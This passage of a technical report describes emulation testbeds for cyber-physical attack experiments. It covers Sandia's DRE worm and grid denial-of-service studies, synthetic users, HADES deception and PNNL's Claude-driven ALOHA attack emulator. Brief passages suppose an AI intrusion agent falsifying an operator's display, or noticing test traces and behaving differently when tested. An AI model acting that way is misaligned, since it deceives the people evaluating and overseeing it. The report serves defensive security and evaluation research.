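Mistakes in the physics can also be easy to miss, because the emulated network carries wrong values as readily as right ones. Sandia National Laboratories' *End-Process Simulations* includes a thermostat program, simplified to teach users how to write a solver. The temperature starts at 25 degrees with a target of 100, but the program gives the initial difference between them the wrong sign, so the temperature falls by one degree before it rises. The error is harmless here, but a similar one in a grid model could change the result of an attack.

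Sandia's descriptions of the field devices differ. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) rate the simulated devices as "low fidelity" and the protocols as high fidelity, while Sahakian and colleagues say the virtual devices have all the functions of real ones. Both can be true, depending on the attack. Generic devices are probably adequate for malware that sends valid commands, as in the Texas study, but they are unsuitable for an attack on a flaw in one manufacturer's firmware, the software built into a device. Sahakian and colleagues suggest running real firmware on virtual hardware as a future compromise between generic and physical devices.

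The solver also limits what an intruder can do. In the Texas test cases, each substation's controller can open and close equipment, but it can adjust only the power and voltage settings of generators because, according to Texas A&M University, PowerWorld's dynamic version supports no other adjustments. An AI agent therefore could not discover an attack that used any other setting, even one that would work on a real grid.

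The Texas grid is synthetic, so it can't be compared with any utility's records. A synthetic grid lets researchers publish their work without exposing a real one, and it is good enough for comparing methods. But the amount of load lost depends heavily on which RTUs control which equipment, and in the Texas study a designer chose that arrangement.

SCEPTRE has recently become easier to use for repeated trials. Sahakian and colleagues report that the software is now fully public and that one mid-sized server can run most models. The documentation for OPAL-RT and RTDS, with examples dated January 2026, explains how to save the simulator's own readings as "ground truth", separately from what the operator's screen shows. It also describes a record of any clock drift between the simulator and the emulation. With these records, researchers could score an AI agent by the power actually lost in the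 simulation, even if the agent had falsified the operator's display.

The main remaining work is to build models automatically from data about real systems and to automate data collection so that researchers can carry out validation and uncertainty quantification. Sahakian and colleagues write that some of this has begun, "but much remains".

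## Repeating the same attack in the DRE project

SECURE's researchers used Dakota for their own studies but did not produce a general tool for other analysts. A later Sandia project, Designing for Resilience through Emulation (DRE), tried to build one for SCEPTRE. *DRE* (Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues, 2025), the final report of this three-year LDRD project, describes two main studies. The team hoped to learn how changing the details of an attack changes the damage it does. In both studies, however, runs with identical settings gave very different results.

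### From input settings to a resilience score

DRE connects Dakota to RevRun, short for Resilience Verification Unit, a set of Python programs that runs SCEPTRE experiments and scores them. A study repeats these steps for every combination of settings:

1. Dakota chooses a value for each input, such as how long an attack lasts.
2. A program called the DRE driver writes the values into RevRun's configuration files. The analyst has to write part of this program, because each model stores its settings in different places.
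3. RevRun starts the emulation, launches the attack and collects data from the network, the computers and the simulated physical process.
4. RevRun compares the data with a baseline run, usually one without an attack, and calculates a resilience score between 0 and 1.
5. The driver returns the score to Dakota.

An earlier Sandia project, ADROC, had used RevRun to rank attacks on a simulated nuclear reactor. *A Cyber-Physical Experimentation Platform for Resilience Analysis* (Thorpe, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) explains how the scoring works. RevRun first calculates a measure for each device, such as the time until a pressure passes its safety limit or the total difference from the baseline. It rescales each measure so that 1 means no loss of function and 0 means the worst result among the experiments being compared. It then uses weighted averages to combine the devices into subgroups, the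 subgroups into four groups (network, hosts, physical process and security), and the groups into one score.

The rescaling makes each attack's score depend on the other attacks scored with it. Suppose attack A disturbs a grid's voltages by a total of 40 units and attack B by 100. If RevRun scales the measure linearly, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0. If the analyst then adds attack C, which disturbs the voltages by 200 units, A's score rises to 0.8 and B's to 0.5. Analysts can therefore compare scores only if RevRun has scaled them together.

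The analyst also chooses the weights. When the DRE team used the scores to automatically pick the best option, weighting the groups separately gave different results from using the overall score.

### A worm in a port's refuelling station

For the first study, the team modelled a refuelling station at a shipping port. A firewall connected its office network, its public-facing servers and the open internet to a control network for the fuel and power systems. The attack was a worm that started in the office network, crossed the firewall to a workstation in the control network and disrupted the station's connection to the power grid.

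The worm ran under CALDERA, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers automatically. CALDERA puts a small program called an agent on each infected machine. The agent regularly contacts, or "beacons" to, a server to collect its next command and report the result of the last one. If the machine is not the worm's target, the server commands the agent to copy itself to another machine.

The team varied CALDERA's beacon rate, which is how often the agents contact the server, and its jitter, which here means extra waiting time between attack steps. Each run lasted an hour. The team expected the resilience score to change steadily with both settings. ADROC's reactor study had given them some reason to expect this, because its faster attacks always did more damage than slower versions of the same attacks.

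But the scores showed little or no relationship to either setting. The team checked for mistakes in the scoring and data collection, then looked for parts of the model that varied from run to run. They concluded that the variation came from the experiment itself and had hidden any effect of the two settings. Because they had not measured the model's normal variation beforehand, they could not trace all of it to particular causes.

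A follow-up study found that most of the variation came from the attack rather than the refuelling station. Most of this variation was in the time the worm took to reach its target, and the final stage, in which the worm disrupted the power connection, added only a little. The team therefore examined how CALDERA carried out the earlier steps.

They found two causes. First, the worm spread through the network in an unpredictable order and at unpredictable times. Second, it could infect the same machine repeatedly, starting another agent each time. A machine without enough memory for all the agents could slow down so much that the worm in effect carried out a denial-of-service attack on its host. Together, these two causes affected the worm's arrival time much more than the beacon rate and jitter did.

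The order of spread can easily hide the effect of a setting. In an invented example, a worm visits nine machines one at a time in random order and spends five minutes on each, about as long as CALDERA spent on a Linux machine in ADROC's tests. One of the nine is the target. The worm finishes with the target after 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 minutes. If slower beaconing adds 30 seconds per machine, the average rises by only 2.5 minutes. With equal numbers of runs at the two beacon rates, the beacon rate would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in arrival times.

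The experimenter would need more than 200 runs at each rate for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Running them one at a time, at an hour each, would take about 18 days.

The team had chosen this model because they believed they understood it, and they had assumed it was deterministic, so that identical settings would always give identical results. The reactor study may have encouraged this assumption. Four of its eight attacks gave the worm the direct route to its target, and the other four made it search. Within each group, the attacks differed only in what the worm did after it arrived, so each group effectively repeated the same journey four times. The worm always arrived in about two minutes with the direct route and about 16 without it. Four repetitions on one network were too few to establish that the worm would behave as regularly on another.

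Earlier work had also considered re-infection. In *ADROC*, Thorpe, Fasano and colleagues (2022) list malware that "may reinfect machines" among the variants they had studied with simple Markov models. In those models, re-infection made little difference to an attacker who took the direct route. But the models recorded only which machines the attacker had reached, so they could not represent a machine running out of memory.

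### Noise studies and spot checks

After the worm study, the team recommended starting every analysis with a noise study, a set of replicates that shows how much the results vary before the experimenter changes any inputs.

To find the source of any variation, the experimenter can test each component separately, or start with the simplest version of the model and add one layer at a time. For the refuelling station, the experimenter could run the station without an attack, then add the worm without its final stage, and then add the final stage. If the results begin to vary when the worm is added, the worm is probably responsible. The experimenter should repeat the study at several settings, because a model's results can be consistent at one setting and vary widely at another.

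The team describes four ways to treat a source of noise:

- Correct it, if it comes from a mistake in the model or the attack.
- Remove it, if it is a by-product of the emulation or irrelevant to the question. For example, an analyst might assume that the weather is always ideal.
- Measure and report it, if the real system or attacker would vary in the same way.
- Ignore it, if it is much smaller than the effects of the inputs.

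The worm's re-infections show how difficult this choice can be. The Morris worm had the same apparent flaw and re-infected machines until they slowed drastically. Stopping the re-infections would make the effect of the beacon rate easier to measure, but the result would apply only to better-written worms. Giving the worm a fixed route would remove even more noise, but doing the same in a trial of an AI intrusion agent would spoil it, because the trial should also measure which route the agent chooses.

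A spot check is a smaller noise study that the experimenter runs while still testing the model. The team picked several settings and ran five to ten experiments at each to see whether the results changed sensibly from one setting to the next. In their second study, spot checks exposed several bugs. The ADROC team similarly reported that the first data from almost every RevRun analysis had revealed a fault or a bad assumption in the model.

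Spot checks usually find common faults but can miss rarer ones. A fault that affects one run in ten has a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five runs (1 − 0.9⁵), a 65 per cent chance in ten runs and an 81 per cent chance in 16.

### A denial-of-service attack on the HARMONIE grid

The refuelling station's results were too noisy for the project's next goal of fitting a surrogate model. A surrogate model is a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slower model, so that analysts can estimate thousands of results without running an emulation for each one. The team therefore switched to a model from HARMONIE, a Sandia project with Texas A&M University. HARMONIE's purpose is to have relays work together to limit the damage from deliberate attacks, as described in the title of *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* (Hossain-McKenzie,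 Jacobs and colleagues, 2022).

The HARMONIE grid has nine buses in three regions, each with its own generator and customers. In the scenario, a physical disruption removes one generator and cuts the lines between two of the regions. This leaves too little power for everyone, so the control system sends commands to disconnect some customers in two regions (load shedding). At the same time, an attacker tries to block those commands with a denial-of-service attack on the control network. If the commands don't get through, all three regions lose power.

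The team varied when the denial-of-service attack started and how long it lasted. In an idealised version, the attack blocks a command if

s < T < s + d

where s is the attack's starting time, d is its duration and T is the time at which the control system sends the command. An attack that starts too late or ends too early has no effect on the load shedding.

This time the team began with a noise study and ran each of ten settings 16 times. One setting had no disruption, one had only the physical disruption, and one had only the denial-of-service attack. The other seven combined the two, with attacks that started between 0 and 360 seconds into the run and lasted between 60 and 360 seconds.

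In the 160 runs, an attack with the same timing sometimes blocked the load shedding and sometimes did not. After consulting HARMONIE's researchers, the team decided to measure this variation instead of removing it. The team also found that the disruption code was fragile with timings its developers had not tried, and recommended a more general version.

The noise study also helped the team improve the scoring by showing which measurements responded to the attack. At first they compared every run with an undisturbed grid, so the scores combined the damage from the physical disruption and the denial-of-service attack. They later used a run with only the physical disruption as the baseline, which isolated the effect of the attack they were varying.

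### Why the surrogate models fitted badly

The team then ran a larger study of 1,440 runs, with 40 replicates for each of 36 combinations of starting time and duration. They had so much trouble processing the data that the results in their report cover only three replicates per combination, or 108 runs (7.5 per cent of the total).

The scores changed abruptly, with values near 0 on one side of the boundary and near 1 on the other, as the timing rule predicts. Suppose the control system sends its command 90 seconds into the run. An attack that starts at 89 seconds and is still running at 90 can block the command, but one that starts at 91 seconds cannot.

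Most surrogate models assume that similar inputs give similar results. Kriging, for example, estimates the result at a new setting from the results at known settings, weighting the nearest ones most heavily. If an attack at 60 seconds scores 0 and one at 120 seconds scores 1, a smooth model might predict 0.5 at 90 seconds, a score that no run would produce without randomness.

The team used three-quarters of the data to fit each surrogate model and the rest to test it. Kriging did best, but all the models performed poorly. The scores for the test settings were all either 0 or 1.

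Randomness made the problem worse. Across all 36 combinations, the score took only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, probably because it was an average of three runs that each either succeeded or failed. If the load shedding works half the time at some setting, an average of three such runs has a standard deviation of 0.29, so even a perfect surrogate model would often seem to be wrong. Including the unused runs, so that the average covered all 40 replicates, would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.08, but would not have removed the cliff.

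The team later analysed more combinations but fewer runs in total, with only one or two replicates at about seven of the settings. Another surrogate model, KPLS, seemed to fit these results reasonably well, but its 99 per cent confidence intervals were very wide. The team ran out of time to test whether any of the surrogate models could replace the emulation in a real analysis.

The poor fit is more discouraging because the team had used their knowledge of the attack to make the task easier, choosing inputs and measures that should have given a smoother surface. They reasoned that if the method failed with this help, it would probably not work without it. Thorpe and colleagues suggest that computer networks may naturally produce more abrupt changes than physical systems, and that future work should try surrogate models that can represent such changes.

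It might be better to model the probability that the load shedding works than to model the score. The timing rule could determine which attacks have any chance of blocking the commands, and the replicates could provide an estimate of how often those attacks succeed. SECURE's mathematical model of Snort worked well for a similar reason. However, someone has to understand the attack well enough to write the rule, whereas a general surrogate model can be built from data alone.

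### Running hundreds of experiments

At the start of the project, RevRun could run only one experiment at a time, which made long studies impractical. It was designed to communicate with a single node, and running several experiments on that node disrupted its data collection. The latest attack in the HARMONIE noise study ended 420 seconds into the run, so 1,440 runs of at least that length, one after another, would take at least seven days.

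The team used Parsl, an open-source tool for running programs in parallel, to make RevRun work on several nodes at once. RevRun takes lists of experiments and nodes, and gives each free node the next experiment. It sends the input files to the node and copies back the results. Since no experiment depends on another, eight nodes could cut seven days to about 21 hours, not counting preparation and data processing.

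RevRun relies on an older version of Parsl because Parsl's developers are withdrawing full support for clusters without software for allocating computing time. The team expects the older version to become incompatible with other software eventually.

Some models cannot run in parallel. When the ADROC team worked on the HARMONIE grid in 2022, an RTDS simulator calculated the grid's electrical behaviour. The RTDS could connect to only one experiment at a time, and someone had to restart the simulation between runs. If the simulator got into an unexpected state, someone had to go and press its power button. The team ran out of time and money before finishing the analysis.

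A few common faults in SCEPTRE and its supporting software also caused runs to fail, so the DRE team had to repeat several experiments after each batch until they set up RevRun to retry failed runs automatically. Because they ran each setting only once, they could not tell whether isolated spikes in their plots showed real changes in the grid's behavior or failed runs. They began running replicates at every setting to find out.

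The team suggests that a future version of the software might detect outliers among replicates and leave them out. That would be risky in a study like HARMONIE's, where one blackout among several runs without one may be a real success for the attacker. Automatic retries carry a similar risk if the attack itself causes the failure. A worm that overloads its host could crash the experiment, and repeating the run until it finished would hide that effect. The safest practice is to record every attempt and the reason for any failure.

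Data handling eventually limited the project more than the number of nodes did. In the ADROC team's version of the HARMONIE model, the simulator sent 30 updates a second for up to about 65 measurements. At that rate, 1,440 seven-minute runs would produce more than a billion readings, not counting network traffic. RevRun's database, Elasticsearch, needed new settings to handle many small data sets, and the team had trouble moving the results into the software that fitted the surrogate models.

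They also found faults in how RevRun recorded network traffic. Its usual tool, Packetbeat, discarded any packet it could not interpret, including CALDERA's beacons, so the team had to run a separate tool during the worm study. Packetbeat could also swap the sender and receiver of a conversation from one run to the next, depending on when it started recording. An analyst comparing replicates might mistake this for a change in the network. The team added support for another recorder, tshark, which avoids these problems but needs strict filters to keep the amount of data manageable.

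### Were earlier studies limited to dozens of runs?

Thorpe and colleagues write that emulation had long been used for training and one-off experiments, and that more recent analyses had run "as many as dozens of experiments". This understates what Sandia had already done. Vugrin and Huang's published data contain 1,000 runs for each scanning scenario, and the DRE report's first author had led SECURE's overload test.

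| Study | Runs analysed | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| ADROC's reactor attacks | 9 | 50 minutes |
| SECURE's command-and-control detection | 400 | 162 seconds |
| SECURE's malware on the Texas grid | 800 | 2.5 minutes |
| SECURE's port scan | 1,000 per scenario | A few minutes |
| SECURE's overload test | 3,038 | A few minutes or less |
| DRE's HARMONIE noise study | 160 | Probably at least 7 minutes |
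| DRE's HARMONIE surrogate models | 108 at first, from 1,440 | Probably at least 7 minutes |

SECURE's 800 malware experiments used SCEPTRE, so the remark is inaccurate even for SCEPTRE alone. It is a fairer description of ordinary practice, such as ADROC's reactor study. The specialists who ran SECURE's large sets of experiments built the software themselves, while DRE aimed to let other analysts run studies of that size without having to build their own.

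DRE's worm chose its own route through a network and needed an hour, while SECURE's port scan followed a fixed procedure and took minutes. At an hour each, even the 400 runs of SECURE's command-and-control study would take almost 17 days one after another, compared with 18 hours for the original. SECURE could also put several copies of an experiment on one node. RevRun still needs a whole node for each copy, so it may leave much of a large node's capacity unused.

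## Synthetic users and background traffic

Most of the emulated networks described so far had no simulated users. The MegaWin desktops held no documents or email, and the SCinet copy omitted all visitor activity.

An intruder who breaks into an ordinary office desktop can often find saved passwords, open connections to file servers, and the credentials that Windows keeps in memory while someone is logged in. An emulated desktop with no simulated user has none of these, and nobody is there to open a malicious email. The intruder also has no background traffic to hide in, and there is no ordinary activity to set off false alarms in a detector. An empty network can therefore make intrusions seem harder and detectors seem better than they would be on a real network.

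The usual remedy is to add background traffic or synthetic users, which are programs that make an endpoint behave as if a person were using it. Many builders give realistic traffic little attention. *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only about 8 per cent of cyber ranges (networks built for training and testing) made it a priority.

### False alarms with and without traffic

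Suppose, using numbers from SECURE's command-and-control study, that Snort is watching ten uninfected workstations at ACME, so every alert is false. If Snort keeps up with the traffic and catches 95 per cent of signatures, the study's formula gives an average of 0.95 × (benign packets per second) × (fraction with the signature) false alerts per second.

The light and heavy rows below use the ends of the ranges Pinar and colleagues chose for these two inputs, and the moderate row uses values in between.

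| Background traffic | Packets per second | Fraction with signature | False alerts per day | Chance of at least one in 16 seconds | Chance of at least ten in 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Light | 50 | 0.001% | 41 | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| Moderate | 200 | 0.01% | 1,642 | 26% | Almost 0% |
| Heavy | 1,000 | 0.1% | 82,080 | Almost 100% | 94% |

On a network with no background traffic, a tester might reasonably set the alarm to go off at the first alert. An infected workstation that sends seven packets a second, 15 per cent of them with the signature, causes about one alert a second, so the alarm would detect it almost immediately and never raise a false alarm. With moderate background traffic, the same alarm would go off about 1,400 times a day even with no infection.

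Waiting for ten alerts, as SECURE did, solves the problem in light and moderate traffic but not in heavy traffic. There, a clean network reaches ten alerts in 94 per cent of 16-second periods, compared with 96 per cent for an infected workstation on an otherwise silent network. Heavy traffic produces 2,000 times as many false alerts as light traffic, so researchers who add background traffic also have to measure how much traffic the real network carries and what it contains.

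Heavy traffic can also help an attacker by overloading the detector. In SECURE's model of the whole attack, the attacker took less time on average to prepare when Snort was dropping packets.

A large organisation produces far more background activity than ten workstations do. Route Fifty's *Turning the tables on hackers* (2018) reports that Sandia's networks experience 1.5 billion "cyber events" a day, or about 17,000 a second, ranging from mistyped passwords to attacks by foreign states.

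### Replayed and generated traffic

The simplest source of traffic is a packet capture, a recording of traffic on a real network that a program replays on the emulated one. The contents are real, which is useful for testing a detector's rules. But the replayed packets don't come from working computers, so if an intruder shuts down the emulated mail server, the recorded mail keeps flowing.

Bowen, Kemerlis and colleagues (2010) also note, in *Automating the Injection of Believable Decoys to Detect Snooping*, that an eavesdropper could recognise a replayed recording by its repeated content, port numbers and packet sequence numbers. Their system changes the names, addresses, dates and timing in each recording before replaying it, and inserts bait such as false passwords. The team broadcast this traffic over Wi-Fi at the 2009 Defcon hacking conference, where staff publicly display intercepted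 passwords. One of the false logins appeared on the display, although the staff turned out to be monitoring the wired network rather than the Wi-Fi signals.

A traffic generator makes new connections instead of repeating old ones. Minimega comes with one called protonuke, which can act as client or server for web pages, email and remote logins. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, protonuke contains about 30,000 emails in four languages, and a single thread can fill a 40-gigabit link. At ACME, protonuke's connections would pass through the real firewall and fail if the intruder shut down the server. But the emails would have nothing to do with ACME, so the intruder couldn't use them to find out who runs the payroll.

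SECURE's background traffic was simpler still and came from a single Python program. Pinar and colleagues argue that tailoring traffic to the research question can be more effective and efficient than using a general-purpose generator. This was reasonable for their study, because Snort inspected packets one at a time. Tailoring traffic is harder for an AI intrusion agent, which might look at anything on the network.

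The project also worked with the Georgia Institute of Technology on a more general approach, generating graphs in which each point is a computer and each line joins two computers that communicate. One part of the work generated graphs with a chosen k-core structure. A k-core is the largest set of points in which each is connected to at least k others in the set. For example, if five IT workers' computers all communicate with one another, they belong to a 4-core. The other part modelled how often the same pair communicates and how this changes over time, fitting the model to data and generating new graphs from it. The team left applying this to computer network traffic for future work.

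Which machines normally contact each other matters for detecting an intruder who moves between them. If 100 desktops normally contact only the same five servers, a connection from one desktop to another stands out. If a carelessly designed traffic generator has each desktop contact a random other desktop every hour, new pairs out of the 4,950 possible will keep appearing, and the intruder's connection will look ordinary.

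Language models can also write traffic records directly. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) describes giving four models protocol rules and statistical limits, but not the original data. Detectors trained only on the resulting records achieved F1 scores of up to 0.956 (F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). This could make detectors easier to train, but the records describe traffic between computers that don't exist, so an intruder would have nothing to attack.

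### Recorded sessions

A more realistic method is to record a person using a virtual machine. Minimega can save the keyboard and mouse input from a session, and a companion program, vncdrone, replays it. According to Sandia National Laboratories, vncdrone looks for virtual machines whose disk has the same name as the recording and starts the replay on all of them. If the recorded person logs in and edits a document, the replay creates a real login and a real document. The input also arrives from outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who lists the running programs will not find one imitating a user.

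Plain replay, however, does not check what is on the screen. If the word processor takes three seconds longer to open than it did in the recording, the first sentence may go into the wrong window. Replaying the same recording on several desktops also produces the same text on each one.

BotSwindler, a system from Columbia University, addressed both problems. Bowen, Prabhu and colleagues (2010) recorded actions such as sending an email, then combined them in different sequences and varied the typing speed, mouse speed and number of mistakes. Before each important step, BotSwindler checks part of the virtual screen to confirm that the expected window has opened.

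The experiment aimed to catch malware that steals passwords. The synthetic user logged in to decoy PayPal, Gmail and bank accounts on an infected machine, and the researchers watched for alerts that someone had used the stolen details. They received 14 alerts from the PayPal and Gmail accounts after running 116 samples of the Zeus malware, and three from the bank accounts after running another 59. Zeus captures what people type, so on an unattended desktop it would have had no passwords to steal. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic users can change what an attacker obtains, though the team did not run the samples without them for comparison.

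### Scripted users

Scripted users can choose among actions instead of following a recording. GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, installs a small program on each machine to operate a real web browser, office software, email and the command line. LARIAT, an older system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also simulates users to test security tools. The institute and Lincoln Laboratory are federally funded centres sponsored by the Defense Department, not Energy Department laboratories.

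*GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of 100 synthetic users in military training exercises. They carried out about 1.65 million actions in 34,579 hours, or roughly 48 an hour each, and the researchers had to slow them down after the first week. Participants in three exercises rated the realism highly, but only 22 of the 62 completed the survey, and no group trained without GHOSTS for comparison.

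GHOSTS also leaves traces. Its programs contacted their control server about 3.7 million times during the exercise. Exercise organisers can ask people to ignore these traces, but an AI intrusion agent that listed the programs on a desktop might find GHOSTS and infer that it was in a test.

Recent systems add more variation. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes Droids, which builds each user's day from simple actions, random choices and tasks that run at the same time. Its simulated attackers use the same building blocks as its ordinary users, which should make the attackers harder to detect from timing alone.

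Oesch, Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to learn users' habits from data. For *D2U* (2021), they recorded which application a person had in the foreground every half-second, then fitted several models to the sequences. A simple Markov chain chooses the next application every five seconds from the current one. If the chance of staying in the word processor is 95 per cent at each step, the chance of staying for ten minutes is 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2 per cent. Real people often stay that long, so the chain's simulated users switched applications far too often.

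The team got better results by choosing the next application first and then drawing the time spent in it from the recorded times. They also used separate models for different kinds of hours, because otherwise the simulated users worked late at night and logged out in the middle of the day. They judged the models mainly by eye, using 42 days of data from one person. A testbed was already running more than 300 of these simulated users to evaluate security products.

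### Users driven by language models

A language model can give a synthetic user a reason for each action. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025) had models browse the web in roles such as a "price-sensitive shopper", then used their traffic to train software that guesses which website a person is visiting from encrypted traffic. This software was more accurate on real people it had not seen before than software trained on five times as much data from scripted browsing. Adding more scripted traffic hardly helped.

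*Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks* tested realism indirectly, by checking whether the traffic helped recognise real behaviour. In the master's thesis *Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM-Driven Browser Automation* (2025), a language model played the operator of an alarm system, and the security experts who judged its behaviour found it convincingly human.

The main drawback for repeated trials is the amount of computation. At GHOSTS's rate of 48 actions an hour, 100 users would need about 19,200 decisions in a four-hour trial, or 1.9 million in 100 trials. An experimenter could reduce the computation by having the model write each user's plan for the day in advance and a script carry it out. The users' behavior would then be easier to repeat exactly, but they would be less able to respond to anything unexpected.

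### Telling synthetic users from real ones

Bowen and colleagues tested BotSwindler on 25 judges, mostly security researchers, graduate students and professionals. Each watched ten videos of less than a minute, five of a person and five of BotSwindler doing the same tasks. The judges were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, partly because judges read the same clue in opposite ways. Some thought that using the Tab key to move around a form was a sign of a person, and others a sign of a program.

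The team also checked typing rhythm, using recordings of 51 people. Two standard machine-learning classifiers gave nearly identical results on the real and generated timings.

Lamp and colleagues examined whole days of traffic, which can show patterns that a minute of video can't, such as whether a user takes lunch breaks. They collected connection records at a university over three terms and labelled each device as human (desktops and laptops) or non-human (such as printers, thermostats and servers). A neural network trained on these records classified devices with 94 to 97 per cent accuracy and gave each day's traffic a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more human-like activity.

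They then scored synthetic users from the Human plugin for CALDERA, running on 14 Linux virtual machines. With the default settings, the average scores were only 0.24 to 0.31, depending on which term's data the team used to train the network. The team changed the plugin so that each user stopped for an hour after a random number of tasks, and the scores rose for all three versions of the network.

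The simulated behaviour may be only part of the reason for the low scores. The neural network had learned to separate office computers from other devices, and the synthetic users ran on a server edition of Linux. Some of the most informative periods were between midnight and 6 a.m., when most traffic probably came from automatic updates. The score therefore partly measures whether a machine looks like an office computer, regardless of who is using it. An intruder could use the same clues, so builders should imitate the machine's automatic traffic as well as the traffic a person generates.

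### HADES and a live intruder

Sandia's High-fidelity Adaptive Deception and Emulation System (HADES) must convince a real adversary. It moves a discovered intruder into a false network instead of shutting them out. When the intruder accesses a group of virtual machines, HADES copies the group into a separate deception network. Sandia National Laboratories' *HADES creates alternate reality to mislead hackers* explains that the copies include disks, memory and data, some of which the defenders have subtly altered. The defenders can then watch the intruder's methods and mislead whoever receives the stolen information.

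Each cloned desktop starts with its user's files and whatever was in memory, so it does not look empty at first. But the real users remain on the original network. Unless something keeps producing email and documents in the copy, the intruder may notice that everyone has stopped working. Sandia News stresses the ability to keep adjusting the false environment so that it stays realistic and continues to change.

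Here too, more realistic environments need more processor time and memory, so fewer fit on each server. Sandia reports that the technique has helped researchers find malware that an adversary had placed in a system, but gives no figures for how long intruders stay deceived.

A deception can be useful even if the intruder has doubts. *Honeyquest* (2024) reviews experiments in which decoys worked on attackers who knew about or suspected them. A defender benefits when a suspicious intruder wastes time checking every file, but suspicion is a problem for an experimenter, because an AI agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would on a real network, even if it carries on attacking.

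### What is lost when users never react

Most synthetic users follow their routine no matter what an intruder does. A real employee might report a strange email, restart a slow computer, or call the IT department about a cursor that moves by itself. The worm in the DRE project slowed some machines so much that real staff would probably have restarted them, which might have stopped the worm.

Suppose that an AI agent reaches its target in 60 per cent of trials with passive users and takes ten noticeable actions along the way. If users have a 5 per cent chance of reporting each action, the chance that nobody reports anything is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. If any report ends the intrusion, the agent's success rate falls from 60 to 36 per cent. A quieter agent with the same success rate against passive users, but only two noticeable actions, would still succeed 54 per cent of the time. Tests with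 passive users therefore miss much of the advantage of stealth.

Emulated networks without synthetic users can also make intrusions too hard. An agent gains nothing from writing a persuasive email if no user can open it, or from phoning the help desk if no one can answer.

Some synthetic users can react to events in limited ways. A GHOSTS user can wait for a particular network event and then respond to it. *ACTING* (2026) describes users whose responses to network events and attempted deception depend on a profile, such as basic or advanced computer skills. With fixed profiles, however, the experimenter largely decides beforehand how well phishing will work. A language model could instead choose whether to click based on the content of each email, but its choices might differ from an office worker's, and comparing the two would require tests on real staff.

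*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders and attackers that change the network independently of the intruder being tested. Defenders can remove an intruder, but they don't replace employees who notice that a colleague's email sounds wrong. None of these studies ran the same intrusion with passive users and again with users who react, so they don't measure how much users' reactions matter.

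## Language-model agents in laboratory testbeds, ALOHA and Stormbreaker

The attackers in Sandia's experiments followed procedures people had written in advance. Nmap scanned the RTUs according to its settings, and CALDERA's worm copied itself until it reached its target. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another Energy Department laboratory, used a language model to choose many of the actions in an attack on a model water treatment plant. Their system, ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), uses Anthropic's Claude. A year later, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Energy Department announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for measuring what such agents can do.

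### Rebuilding an attack from a description

Defenders usually learn about an attack on another organisation from a written report. To find out whether the attack would work on their own systems, they have to rebuild and run it. This is called adversary emulation, where "emulation" means imitating an attacker rather than building a network of virtual machines. CALDERA can run the steps, but people still have to enter many of the settings and fix errors. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), a complex attack might have 100 steps, and rebuilding it can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

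Loc Truong, a data scientist at PNNL, received funding to automate this work in late 2024 and built a prototype in early 2025. The user gives ALOHA a plain-English description of an attack, either a real one or one they want to try. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* reports that Claude expands the description into detailed steps, which CALDERA runs on a test network. ALOHA checks whether each step had the intended effect and, if one fails, can change the next action and continue.

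The PNNL team also gave Claude prepared tools for common network actions. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that one of these tools was unreliable. When it failed during one run, Claude switched to a different known technique and achieved the same result. IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026) describes a much simpler demonstration, in which ALOHA had to find a test machine's network address. The first command was not available on that machine, so ALOHA used another.

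A person supervises ALOHA mainly before and after each run. Before a run, they write the description and choose which defences are in place. Afterwards, they can read a log of the tools and commands ALOHA used, change the defences and replay the attack. No public account describes a person approving individual steps.

The main safeguard is running the attack in an isolated, offline copy of the target system, where a mistake cannot damage a working plant. However, ALOHA needs a connection to Claude, and PNNL does not explain how the team kept that connection separate from the network under attack.

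### What took three hours

The water plant was part of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a group of test platforms that PNNL helps run for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. PNNL reports that ALOHA took three hours there to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps, which would normally have taken weeks.

PNNL researcher Kristopher Willis gave a second example in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. He recalled that a person had needed 20 to 30 days to turn the Conti ransomware group's 30- to 40-page playbook, leaked a few years earlier, into working attack steps. He said ALOHA took about an hour.

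Neither example is a controlled comparison, because nobody reports giving the same attack to both ALOHA and a team of people. The accounts differ on what the three hours refer to. PNNL describes them as the time needed to defend the plant, while Anthropic describes them as PNNL's estimate of the time needed to reconstruct the attack. Anthropic's version is more plausible, since the "weeks" in the comparison also refer to reconstruction. The three hours probably exclude the time the researchers spent writing the prepared tools.

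Even so, ALOHA was almost certainly faster. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, 40 times as long as ALOHA took. If PNNL had overestimated the human time tenfold, ALOHA would still have been four times as fast.

Truong also said that a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. But 100 steps in three hours averages nearly two minutes per step, so ALOHA must have spent most of the time on something else, such as planning, failed attempts or waiting for the plant to respond.

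The Conti example may make ALOHA look better than it would on a new attack. The playbook had been public for years, so Claude may have been trained on it or on analyses of it. Willis pointed out, however, that ALOHA coped with an English translation containing incorrect commands, which suggests that it was doing more than copying the text.

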